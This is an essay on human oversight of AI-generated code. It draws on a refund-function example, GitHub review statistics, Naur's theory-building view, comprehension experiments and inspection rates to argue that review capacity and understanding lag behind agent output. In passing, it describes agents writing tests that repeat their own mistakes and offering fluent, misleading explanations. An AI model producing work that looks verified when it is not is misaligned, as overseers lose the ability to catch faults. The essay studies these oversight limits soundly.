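# Can People Oversee Software They Neither Wrote Nor Read?

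## What overseeing unread software involves

Overseeing software means taking responsibility for what it does. The overseer judges whether it works as it should, and can reject it, correct it or switch it off if it doesn't. Programmers have long done this for one another, largely by reading each other's work. Since 2025, AI systems have produced a growing share of new software, and the overseer has often neither written nor read it. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, set out the worry about people being responsible for work that a machine now does in industrial plants. The same worry now applies to software on a very large scale.

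### A refund function

Source code is the text of a program, in a language such as Python that people can read and computers can run. Suppose a company sells a subscription for $30 a month and promises customers who cancel early their money back for the unused part of the month. The rule fits in two lines:

```python
def refund(price, days_used):
    return round(price * (30 - days_used) / 30, 2)
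```

The first line names the function and its two inputs. The second line calculates the unused share of the 30 days, multiplies it by the price and rounds to the cent. At a price of $30, a customer who leaves after 15 days gets $15.

A test is code that runs the function on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. One test might check that 15 days of use gives $15 back, and another that zero days gives back the full $30. The function passes both but is wrong in eight months of the year. In a 28-day February, a customer who leaves after 14 days has used half the month and should get $15, but gets $16. In a 31-day month, a customer who cancels on the last day gets a refund of minus $1. A fault that raises no error and passes the available tests is called a silent defect. Silent defects are harder for an overseer to catch than crashes, which are easy to notice.

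A few years ago an employee would have typed those two lines. Today the employee may type "add refunds for early cancellation and make sure the tests pass" and leave the rest to a coding agent. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the request to the model. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The harness carries out the action, sometimes only after the user approves it, then adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. The paper describes a range of uses, from a developer approving every action to an agent taking a bug report and returning a finished change. The agent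 may also write the tests, so the same mistake about months can end up in both the code and the tests.

The finished change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that shows which lines would be added and which removed. Someone then merges it into the program or rejects it. In code review, a person or tool other than the author examines the proposal before that decision. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, each project decides whether merging requires a review, and a reviewer can click to approve a change without reading it.

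### Author, reader, or neither

The person responsible for the refund function may be its author, who worked out the rule and chose the number 30, or a reader, who went through the code without having written it. Or they may have done neither, and only typed the request, seen the tests pass, perhaps tried a cancellation on the screen, read the agent's summary and approved. Typing the request does not make them the author in this sense, because the agent decided the length of a month, which "Add refunds for early cancellation" did not specify.

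It isn't always clear whether someone wrote the software they oversee. Someone who wrote a page of instructions, including a line that refunds follow calendar days, knows more about the function than someone who approved it with little scrutiny. This also makes it hard for researchers to count independent reviews. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in public GitHub activity, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable share for people's own pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

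The overseer's job matters as much as their position. Approving one change means deciding whether these two lines may join the program, while auditing a system means deciding whether all the billing code, including code added years ago, handles taxes, discounts, failed payments and refunds as the company promised. Suppose a later pull request lets customers buy a year for $300 and stores that sum in the same price field. The change may look sound to its reviewer because it doesn't include the refund function. But a customer who cancels the annual plan after 40 days now gets a refund of minus $100. Someone has to see both pieces of code together to catch this error, and a person can carefully approve every change without ever being in a position to do so.

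### How common the unread program has become

Agents now start a large share of changes to software. GitHub's annual report on platform activity, *Octoverse* (2026), says that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That comes to 110 million pull requests in a month, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figure counts first drafts, which a person may have later rewritten or discarded. It is also a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Rojas also notes that it does not count lines of code, and that agents' pull requests go through the same review and merge process as all others. That process offers limited reassurance,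 because many projects require little before merging.

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by Sonar, in which people who already used AI at work estimated that it had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures measure different things in different populations, so their average would be meaningless.

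The most carefully defined company figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, counting only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The stricter figure is probably low, because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated material that no person typed either. The typical engineer there was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but raw volume is still the relevant measure for an overseer because somebody would have to read the code. Anthropic reports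 that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

None of these figures measures how much code is left unread. At a company where Claude writes 80% of the lines, engineers could read all of them or none.

Review records come closer to measuring oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough mark of popularity) and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Where there was a review, AI systems alone had done it in 59% of cases. These counts imply that a person took a recorded part in reviewing about 16% of the agents' pull requests. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the share with any human reviewer was about 30% for agents' work and 31% for people's. Much of the neglect therefore seems to depend on the project rather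 than on whether an agent wrote the code. The paper also counts human review loosely, including comments that say only "done" or tell an agent to fix something.

Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, in a different sample, and found a more encouraging trend. In mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen toward the human baseline of about 14%. They warn that other defensible ways of counting can reverse the direction of their findings on review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 288 of 364 manually inspected merged agent pull requests showed no visible round of feedback and no edits from a reviewer. The results varied greatly by product, with feedback or reviewer edits visible in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

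All of these studies rely on review records, which can mislead because a developer can read a change closely in an editor and merge it without comment, or formally approve it without reading it. The studies also provide little evidence about private company code. Asking people directly has other problems. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. However, a vendor of AI code review paid for the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

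So nobody has a good estimate of how much code goes unread. Even the reassuring 14% means something different for agents than for people, because a programmer has worked through their own change even if nobody reviews it, whereas no person may have worked through an agent's unreviewed change.

### Hits, false alarms and the human judge

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real faults they detect, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, because one who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and one who approves everything has no false alarms.

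In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 pull requests, 20 of which contain a serious fault. The reviewer flags 70% of the faulty changes (the hit rate) and 5% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). That makes 14 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the flags point to a real fault. Of the 937 approved changes, 6 are faulty. Review is therefore useful, since an approved change has about a 0.6% chance of a serious fault instead of 2%, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is sound. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reviewing them would be right 98% of the time but would catch no faults. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 14 here. If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is one and the reviewer's verdict provides no information about whether a change is faulty.

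This is the difficulty for scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. In another, one AI system criticises another's work and a person weighs the criticism. AI code reviewers work in a similar way. The hope is that judging an argument takes less skill than finding the fault, and often it does. If one system points out that February has 28 days and suggests trying a cancellation after 14 days, a person who could never have written the function can see the problem in a minute.

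The person still has to be competent. The opposing system might reply that many businesses treat every month as 30 days, which is a respectable convention. A judge who does not know what this company promised cannot settle the matter and will probably side with whichever system sounds more sensible. The person also has to be paying attention. A judge who has sided with the defence two hundred times in a row, and now does so by habit, would give the same verdict whether the function was right or wrong. If developers then train a system on such verdicts, it learns to produce whatever that judge will accept. If another AI system does the judging, someone competent and attentive must still decide whether to trust it.

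### The chain an overseer must complete

To deal with the refund error, an overseer has to suspect a fault, know how the software should behave, obtain evidence, interpret it and act on it.

The overseer first has to suspect a problem, and nothing in the example gives them a reason to. The tests pass, customers who receive a dollar too much do not complain, and the agent reports in its summary that refunds work. Someone has to think of checking how the software handles months of different lengths. That person then needs to know the right answer, which is not in the code. Counting every month as 30 days is a mistake only because the company promised to refund the unused part of the actual month. That promise is in the terms of service, or in the memory of whoever wrote them.

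Evidence is easy to get in this case. The overseer can read the second line, run the function on a February cancellation or go through last February's payments. Interpreting the evidence is harder. A tired reviewer who sees $16 where $15 should be may put the difference down to tax or rounding, or ask the agent and accept a fluent explanation of the 30-day convention. Finally, the overseer has to act, which takes authority. A junior employee who is sure of the fault but cannot block the release is not overseeing the software. If the function has been live for a year, past refunds also need correcting.

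Oversight fails if any one of these steps fails. An overseer who succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, completes all five only 59% of the time. Strength at one step can't make up for weakness at another, because the whole process succeeds no more often than its weakest step. For example, even an overseer with every testing tool on the market won't run a test for February if nobody considers that months differ in length.

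## What authors know about a program that others do not

A programmer who writes the refund function by hand has to choose a number to divide by. A careful one who types 30 will probably remember that February is shorter. They may then notice that the function receives a price and a number of days but no date, so it cannot determine which month the customer is in, and decide to leave the 30 until someone changes the page that calls the function. The finished code contains the 30 but none of this reasoning. Its author knows that the number is a stopgap, what goes wrong because of it, and what else would have to change to fix it. Someone who reads the same two lines later has to suspect a problem before they can work any of this out.

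Comments and design documents can record some of what a program's author knows. But whoever writes them has to guess what later readers will ask, and whatever seemed too obvious or minor to write down disappears when the author leaves.

### A program as a theory

The best-known account of this knowledge is *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that the main result of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. In that sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

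On this view, the author can do three things that nobody can learn to do from the documents alone. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to and which parts the program leaves out. They can justify why each piece is the way it is. And when someone asks for a change, they can see which existing part of the program it resembles and fit it in there. The last ability matters most to Naur, because nearly all software changes after its first release. Given the request for annual plans, for example, whoever wrote the refund function would probably see at once that its division by 30 doesn't work for a year's price, which a stranger could miss because the price field has room for another price.

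Naur argued that a program's theory cannot be fully written down, because using it depends on recognising similarities. Nobody can reduce such recognition to criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Someone who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration, but doesn't see that it applies to both a pendulum and a planet, doesn't have Newton's theory. Adding rules for applying the rules doesn't solve the problem, since those need applying too. Naur concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

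That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Physics students learn to recognise pendulum problems largely from textbooks and practice, even though no textbook contains a complete rule for recognising them. A reader may still acquire a skill from worked examples when nobody can write it out in full, and a program is a large worked example. Naur softens the claim almost immediately, saying that rebuilding a theory is costly, should happen only in exceptional cases and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite fit the code. This weaker claim is more useful for thinking about oversight, and it can be tested.

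### Programs that outlive their authors

Naur gave two examples from practice. In the first, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the original authors. Its members were motivated and competent, but in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The additions would have worked as patches but ruined the simplicity of the design. The original authors spotted the problem instantly each time and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

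Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without access to the first group. After about ten years, a member of that group learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly had problems, which the producer's staff could usually solve easily.

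He drew on cases like these to describe programs as alive or dead. In his terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and giving useful results for years. People discover that it is dead only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

These are two anecdotes, one of them partly second-hand, and there is no comparison with a compiler that kept its authors for ten years, which might have decayed as well. Naur doesn't dwell on it, but the second group got the compiler they wanted. Plenty of banks and government offices also run programs whose authors retired long ago, so strangers can evidently keep software working. In the compiler case, though, they lost the ability to tell a change that fits the design from one that merely works. An overseer needs something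 close to that ability when a proposed change passes its tests.

In an experiment reported in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 computing students worked on an unfamiliar online shop of about 250 files, with a guide to the important ones. They had to add user registration, some with ChatGPT and some with only ordinary web search, and then add login with no outside help. Ten managed the first task. Only three managed the second, taking about 24 minutes on average after spending 52 on the first. Most of the others could draw a decent diagram of how the relevant parts fitted together but got stuck on the details of making them work. So a newcomer can learn enough of a program's theory from code and documents to make a further, closely related change, but most of these students didn't, even though the researchers had chosen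 familiar features and written the guide for them.

### Faults planted in one's own code

None of this measures how much having written a program helps people catch its faults. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) come closest in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They compared the same people in three situations: when they had written the code, when they had prompted a chatbot for it, and when they had never seen it.

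The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each received three small programming problems: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. They solved one by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which situation, and in what order, so that an easy problem or growing tiredness wouldn't favour one situation. Participants read each description before learning whether they could use the chatbot. The researchers didn't tell them that a test of understanding would follow, since that might have made them study the code unusually hard. Their solutions had to pass the researchers' tests before they could move on.

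The experimenter then planted faults in each solution, such as an off-by-one count, a reversed condition, a plus changed to a minus, or an "else if" changed to a plain "if". The code still compiled, and participants got it back with the description of what it should do. They had to mark the faults by reading alone. For the problem they had never solved, they got a prepared solution with faults in it.

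| | Wrote it themselves | Prompted a chatbot for it | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults planted | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time on the task | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, plain average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted estimate | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
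| Found faults that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for the problem, the order and each person's experience, and gives less weight to a few very slow attempts. By these estimates, unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per fault as self-written code. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.) The difference between unseen and prompted code is large and clear. The difference between prompted and self-written code is less certain. People needed about 22% less time per fault for code they had written than for code they had prompted, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%. The difference in faults found between these two kinds of code was 12 out of 140.

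People who prompt for code, then, seem much closer to authors than to strangers in what they know about it, but it isn't clear that prompting is the reason. Participants spent an average of 14 and a half minutes on the problem they solved with the chatbot, trying out answers, repairing them and getting a hint whenever a solution failed the tests. The chatbot was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and on the grading problem it had failed on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials. A person who has to fix a chatbot's mistakes learns something about the code. Someone who asks a 2026 coding agent for a refund function and gets a working version a minute later has had far less chance to learn this way, and may know little more than the participants who only read the description.

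The experiment contains hints of this. In an exploratory analysis, participants who kept more of the chatbot's lines, and who pasted more of the problem description into their prompts, were slower to find faults afterwards. Doing both was worse than doing either alone. Five participants said they later knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while solving the problems.

The inserted faults gave authors an advantage that real ones often wouldn't. When an experimenter changes a plus to a minus in code you wrote half an hour ago, the code no longer matches what you remember. Participants attributed well over half of their finds in self-written code to memory. But a real silent defect has usually been there from the start. An author who never thought about February remembers the 30 as correct, so comparing the code with that memory only confirms the mistake. The 88.5% is therefore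 a poor guide to how often authors catch their own original errors.

Participants also had the correct specification in front of them. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the part of an author's knowledge that Naur cared about most, which is what the program is for and why it is written the way it is. The programs were single methods that a stranger could read in four minutes, and nobody had weeks to forget their own code. Participants varied widely in experience. Oddly, each extra year of professional work went with slightly slower fault-finding, while a higher self-rating in programming went with much faster work. How the gap grows with program size is unknown, although several participants expected it to grow quickly.

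The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, and the later search took them about 30 seconds longer. Oertel and colleagues therefore describe the debt in their setting as small and promptly repaid. That seems right for productivity, but an overseer has more reason to worry about the extra faults that went undetected, because the time saved does not make up for them.

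### When the tool does more of the work

A person using a coding agent may contribute only a few requests. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users sent about six prompts on average, finished faster, and built games that met more of the requirements.

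The students then answered questions about their own code. In some questions, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and had to pick the one in their program. The chatbot users scored 96% and the agent users scored 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The agent users also did worse at saying what a given piece of their code was for, scoring 63% against the chatbot users' 86%. This is more worrying than failing to recognise the code's wording, which isn't serious in itself because an overseer can always open the file.

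Agent users did about as well, however, at predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a particular line (74% against 75%). Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their site behaves without learning the code. The second explanation would be encouraging, because predicting the effect of a change is a large part of judging it. The two groups also did about equally well at extending their games without the agent. The researchers suggest, based on their model, that agent users started from better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out.

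The gap may be clearest when people are asked about the reasons behind code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment in which 69 people each did one programming task with AI tools and one without, then answered questions about what they had produced. The odds of a correct answer were a little over half as high with AI as without it. The effect was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the person had implemented something in a certain way, and not for questions about where the code did something. One would expect this from Naur's account, since readers can see where a piece of code is but often can't see the reason for it.

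The loss appears to happen during the work. It doesn't come from faster forgetting later. In a study of 55 students by Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, those with ChatGPT earned higher marks for their code than those with ordinary web search (89% against 69%) and recalled less about it straight afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later both groups had lost only a point or two. An earlier study that Bergh and Vassar cite found no significant effect on what beginners retained, so the result isn't universal. (Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar library, concerns the learning of a skill more than knowledge of one's own program.)

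Other experiments measure what people learn about the code surrounding their change, and the averages mostly show no effect. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub's Copilot assistant and then with it. Their work passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. On questions about the application, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference well within chance. A sample of 15 could easily miss a moderate loss of understanding. The fixed order would also tend to hide any loss, because the students already knew the application better by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their second score.

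Alakmeh and colleagues also found little difference between their groups, with average comprehension scores of 0.59 for students who had ChatGPT and 0.62 for those who did not. They then sorted the students into three types by how much they depended on AI to understand, plan and carry out the work. The eight students they called "AI-steered" averaged 0.36, and the other two types averaged 0.76 and 0.73. But the researchers used the students' comprehension answers and diagrams to sort them, so the sorting itself produced some of the difference. Three of the eight also did badly on the first task even though they had no AI for it. Weak understanding may well lead people to rely on AI, as well as result from it.

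The same caution applies to findings about good habits. After writing some of the code, participants in Qiao and colleagues' study who understood more went back to look at it nearly five times as often as the rest. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those who accepted changes file by file scored higher than those who let changes through automatically. But there were only seven of them, they already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average for students who had written their own code. Reading the code as an agent writes it probably helps, but none of these studies assigned people to do it.

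People have a rough sense of what they don't understand. In studies by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher did better on the tests. However, more than half of Oertel and colleagues' participants gave their prompted code and their own code the same rating.

### Cognitive debt

All these experiments test individuals, within an hour or two of the work or at most two days later. But software usually belongs to a team whose members change over the years. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Alakmeh and colleagues use a related term, comprehension debt, for the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) gives the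 fullest account of cognitive debt as a property of teams.

Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, starts from technical debt, a term programmers have used since the 1990s for the extra work that messy or hurried code causes later. People and tools can find this debt in the code and clean it up, and AI may make that easier. Cognitive debt is in people's minds, and it grows when a team's shared understanding of its system fades faster than the team renews it. She adds intent debt, which arises when nobody has written down the goals, constraints and reasons behind a system. Even if its code is tidy, the company in the refund example has intent debt if no document records its promise about the unused part of the month, and cognitive debt if nobody who works on billing knows how the function counts days.

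She asks that the team as a whole know enough to change the system safely, and that its members know whom to ask. She doesn't require anyone to understand all of it, which was never realistic for large programs. The debt is therefore hard for any one developer to notice, because each can reasonably assume that a colleague understands the parts they don't. When an agent answers their questions, they have no reason to ask their colleagues and so don't find out that none of them understands those parts either.

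Storey's main example, from a February 2026 blog post, is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but according to Storey, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Her other warning signs include reluctance to change the code and dependence on one or two people who still understand it.

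The story is plausible and resembles the decline of Naur's compiler, only much faster, but it is weak evidence. Student teams were getting stuck halfway through the term long before they had AI, and there was no similar team without AI to compare with this one. Nobody seems to have measured a professional team's shared understanding before and after it adopted coding agents. The experiments on individuals make it likely that such teams are building up some cognitive debt, but they don't show how much or whether it compounds.

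Most of the remedies are old practices used for a new purpose. In the blog post, Storey suggests requiring that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. At the rate Anthropic's engineers now merge code, that rule would use up much of the time the agents save. She also recommends sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write, and having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way so that the team can relearn it. The last idea is a less laborious version of Naur's advice to throw a dead program away and start afresh, but it helps only if the team is more involved in the second attempt than it was in the first.

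### Rebuilding it later, or doing without

Storey records two objections from practitioners. One is that a team can reconstruct what it needs to know when the need arises. On this view, studying code in advance is a waste of time when the code may never cause trouble, particularly if an AI system can explain any file in seconds.

This objection has a good deal of truth for small pieces of code. Oertel and colleagues' participants found two thirds of the faults in a program they had never seen, in about four minutes and without help. Reconstructing an absent author's intent is harder but not hopeless. However, the objection wrongly assumes that something will prompt the team to look. A crash or an angry customer would, but the refund function causes neither when it overpays by a dollar every February. An author who left the 30 there as a stopgap has a reason to come back to it, while a team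 that plans to understand the function when a problem comes up will never open the file. And if the promise to customers was never written down, an AI system that explains the function cannot tell that the 30 is wrong.

The other objection is that most of this understanding is unnecessary. Managers have long answered for work they couldn't do themselves, and they judge it by results. Storey partly agrees, saying that the understanding may not need to cover the details of the code. Naur's account also allows for this, since the first thing he says an author knows is how the program relates to the world. A billing manager who has never seen Python code, but who knows what the company promised and thinks to test a cancellation in February, will catch the refund error faster than a programmer who looks only at the code.

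How far above the code an overseer can safely work depends on the fault. The manager knows enough to catch an error that shows in a single refund, but that knowledge is less help with the annual plans. The manager could try cancelling one, but has no particular reason to pick day 40, when the refund is negative, over day 10, when it is a believable $200. Someone who knew that the code used the same division by 30 for both plans would know which day to pick. A conventional manager can usually ask such a person on the staff. When an agent wrote all the code and nobody read it, the manager can still ask the agent, but has to judge the answer without help from anyone who knows the code.

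## Finding faults by reading code, and how much can be read

Even when nobody at a company knows a piece of code, someone can still read it. Programmers read each other's code for decades before AI wrote any, and some measured the results. An overseer needs to know from those measurements what share of faults a careful reader finds and how many lines that reader covers in an hour.

### Inspections

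*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the classic procedure, which teams at IBM used to examine their programs. A team had about four people, including the coder, a tester and a moderator, who usually came from an unrelated project. Each first studied the material alone, along with a checklist of clues to common errors. Then they met with the specifications at hand, and a reader, usually the coder, talked the others through every piece of logic and every branch. Fagan spells this out for designs and says that code inspections keep the same essentials. The team noted errors but did not look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one aim at a time. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team was supposed to inspect all of it again.

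Fagan's most complete figures come from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, which runs each part of a program separately, found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Inspection therefore caught 82% of the known errors.

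That hit rate is impressive, but it comes from one program and counts only known errors. A silent defect like the one in the refund function would be missing from both the errors found and the total. Fagan mentions another case in which inspection found about two thirds of the reported errors.

Inspection was slow. For systems code, which runs the machine itself, Fagan recommended preparing at 125 lines an hour and covering 150 an hour in the meeting. The Aetna team prepared at 709 lines an hour and covered 539 an hour in meetings. Sessions were limited to two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that, and to two a day. With four people, the systems rates come to about 59 hours of labour per thousand lines before anyone fixes anything, or 17 lines per person-hour. Aetna's rates come to about 77 lines per person-hour. A typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, with half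 a million new and changed lines, could require some 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people.

Fagan argued that inspections saved more than they cost, because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on. Aetna's program took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, against a forecast of 62. The argument is weaker with coding agents because an agent may make a late repair in a few minutes, although the harm a fault does before anyone notices it still costs as much as before.

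### What ordinary review catches

Most companies later adopted a lighter form of review, in which colleagues read a change on their own screens and leave comments. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed developers, surveyed them and their managers, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. The main reason people gave for reviewing was to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than people expected, and did more to spread knowledge and keep team members aware of each other's work.

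Security faults are a harder test, because vulnerable code often works perfectly for honest users. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three standard types, such as SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into a form field. None of the 30 found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't reliably better. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they probably found more partly because they were more willing to flag things.

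Reviewers also miss what they aren't looking for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on in code review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey brought the subject up, 111 said they always consider it. In another experiment, many developers who had overlooked a vulnerability found it once they were warned it was there, though 60 participants still couldn't. Those who found it after the warning had lacked suspicion, the first link in the overseer's chain. Telling the other 60 to be more careful wouldn't have helped, because they lacked the understanding to find it.

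The share of faults people find by reading code varies with the conditions. A trained team with the coder in the room found 82%, and Oertel and colleagues' participants found two thirds of the faults planted in tiny, unfamiliar programs. The rate is lower for vulnerabilities that nobody has told reviewers to look for. One half is a fair rough estimate for a competent reviewer reading alone, though it may be too high.

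### When the author is a model

All of these figures come from people reading code that other people wrote. In such code, confusing names, leftover debugging lines and missing tests suggest that the author was rushed or struggling, and a sensible reviewer slows down there. An agent produces neat names, helpful comments and passing tests whether or not its code is correct, so neatness is no longer much evidence of care.

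Intent is also harder to infer when an agent wrote the code. If a colleague's billing code divides by 30, the reviewer can assume the colleague had a reason, perhaps a bad one, and that it probably relates to this company. An agent may have picked 30 because a lot of billing code uses it, in which case the reviewer can't infer from the number what this company wanted.

In Fagan's procedure, the coder explained the work to three colleagues, and the questions this prompted exposed the errors. An employee who prompted an agent to write the code can attend the meeting but can't give that explanation.

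These are mostly arguments, and much of the evidence for them is testimony. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its central claim is that agents make software better or worse depending on how the team reviews and how much its members know. They present the links as hypotheses to test, and warn that enthusiasts and vendors write a disproportionate share of such material, some of it possibly with AI. The links are useful as a record of what programmers believe, but they aren't measurements.

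The measurements are fewer and less dramatic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. The study compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed to ask more questions to understand the code, though trickier work may also be more likely to get the label. In public GitHub projects, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes merged several times faster than people's and attracted less discussion per line. These opposite results must come partly from differences between the projects, including what they require before a merge.

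There is a decent case that the missing author doesn't matter. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how Fiona Fung's team, which builds the coding agent Claude Code, stopped looking for the person behind a change. Claude contributed to every change, so the team now asks Claude what it would have asked the author. An agent answers at once, can search the whole codebase, and is available when a human author would be away or have left the company. Human authors also forget their reasons. If the company has kept the record of the agent's run, it may even include the step at which the agent chose 30, a detail most programmers don't record.

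Without that record, though, an agent asked next month has to infer a reason from the code, as a new colleague would, but faster and more fluently. Anthropic sells the product, and the post gives no figures on how often the answers are right.

### The capacity sum

Suppose a company produces 20,000 new lines of code a day and has ten reviewers. Each reads for two hours a day at 300 lines an hour, a rate between Fagan's for systems code and Aetna's for business code. Together they read 6,000 lines a day, or 30% of the new code. If faults are spread evenly and reviewers catch half of those in the code they read, they find 15% of all the faults.

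The general rule is a multiplication:

share of faults found = share of faults in the code people read × hit rate

The number of faults found is limited both by how much code reviewers read and by how many of the faults in it they catch. Reading every line would take 34 reviewers and still leave half the faults in place. Perfect reviewers would find only 30% of the faults if they read 30% of the code. Returning to Fagan's methods would not help either. Ten people with two hours each, working in teams of four at Aetna's rates, would get through about 1,500 lines a day. Even if they matched Aetna's 82% detection rate, which included the design inspections, they would find around 6% of the faults. At the rates for systems code, they would cover 340 lines a day.

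Assuming two hours of review a day may also be optimistic. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. That is under three hours in a 40-hour week, compared with the ten hours assumed here.

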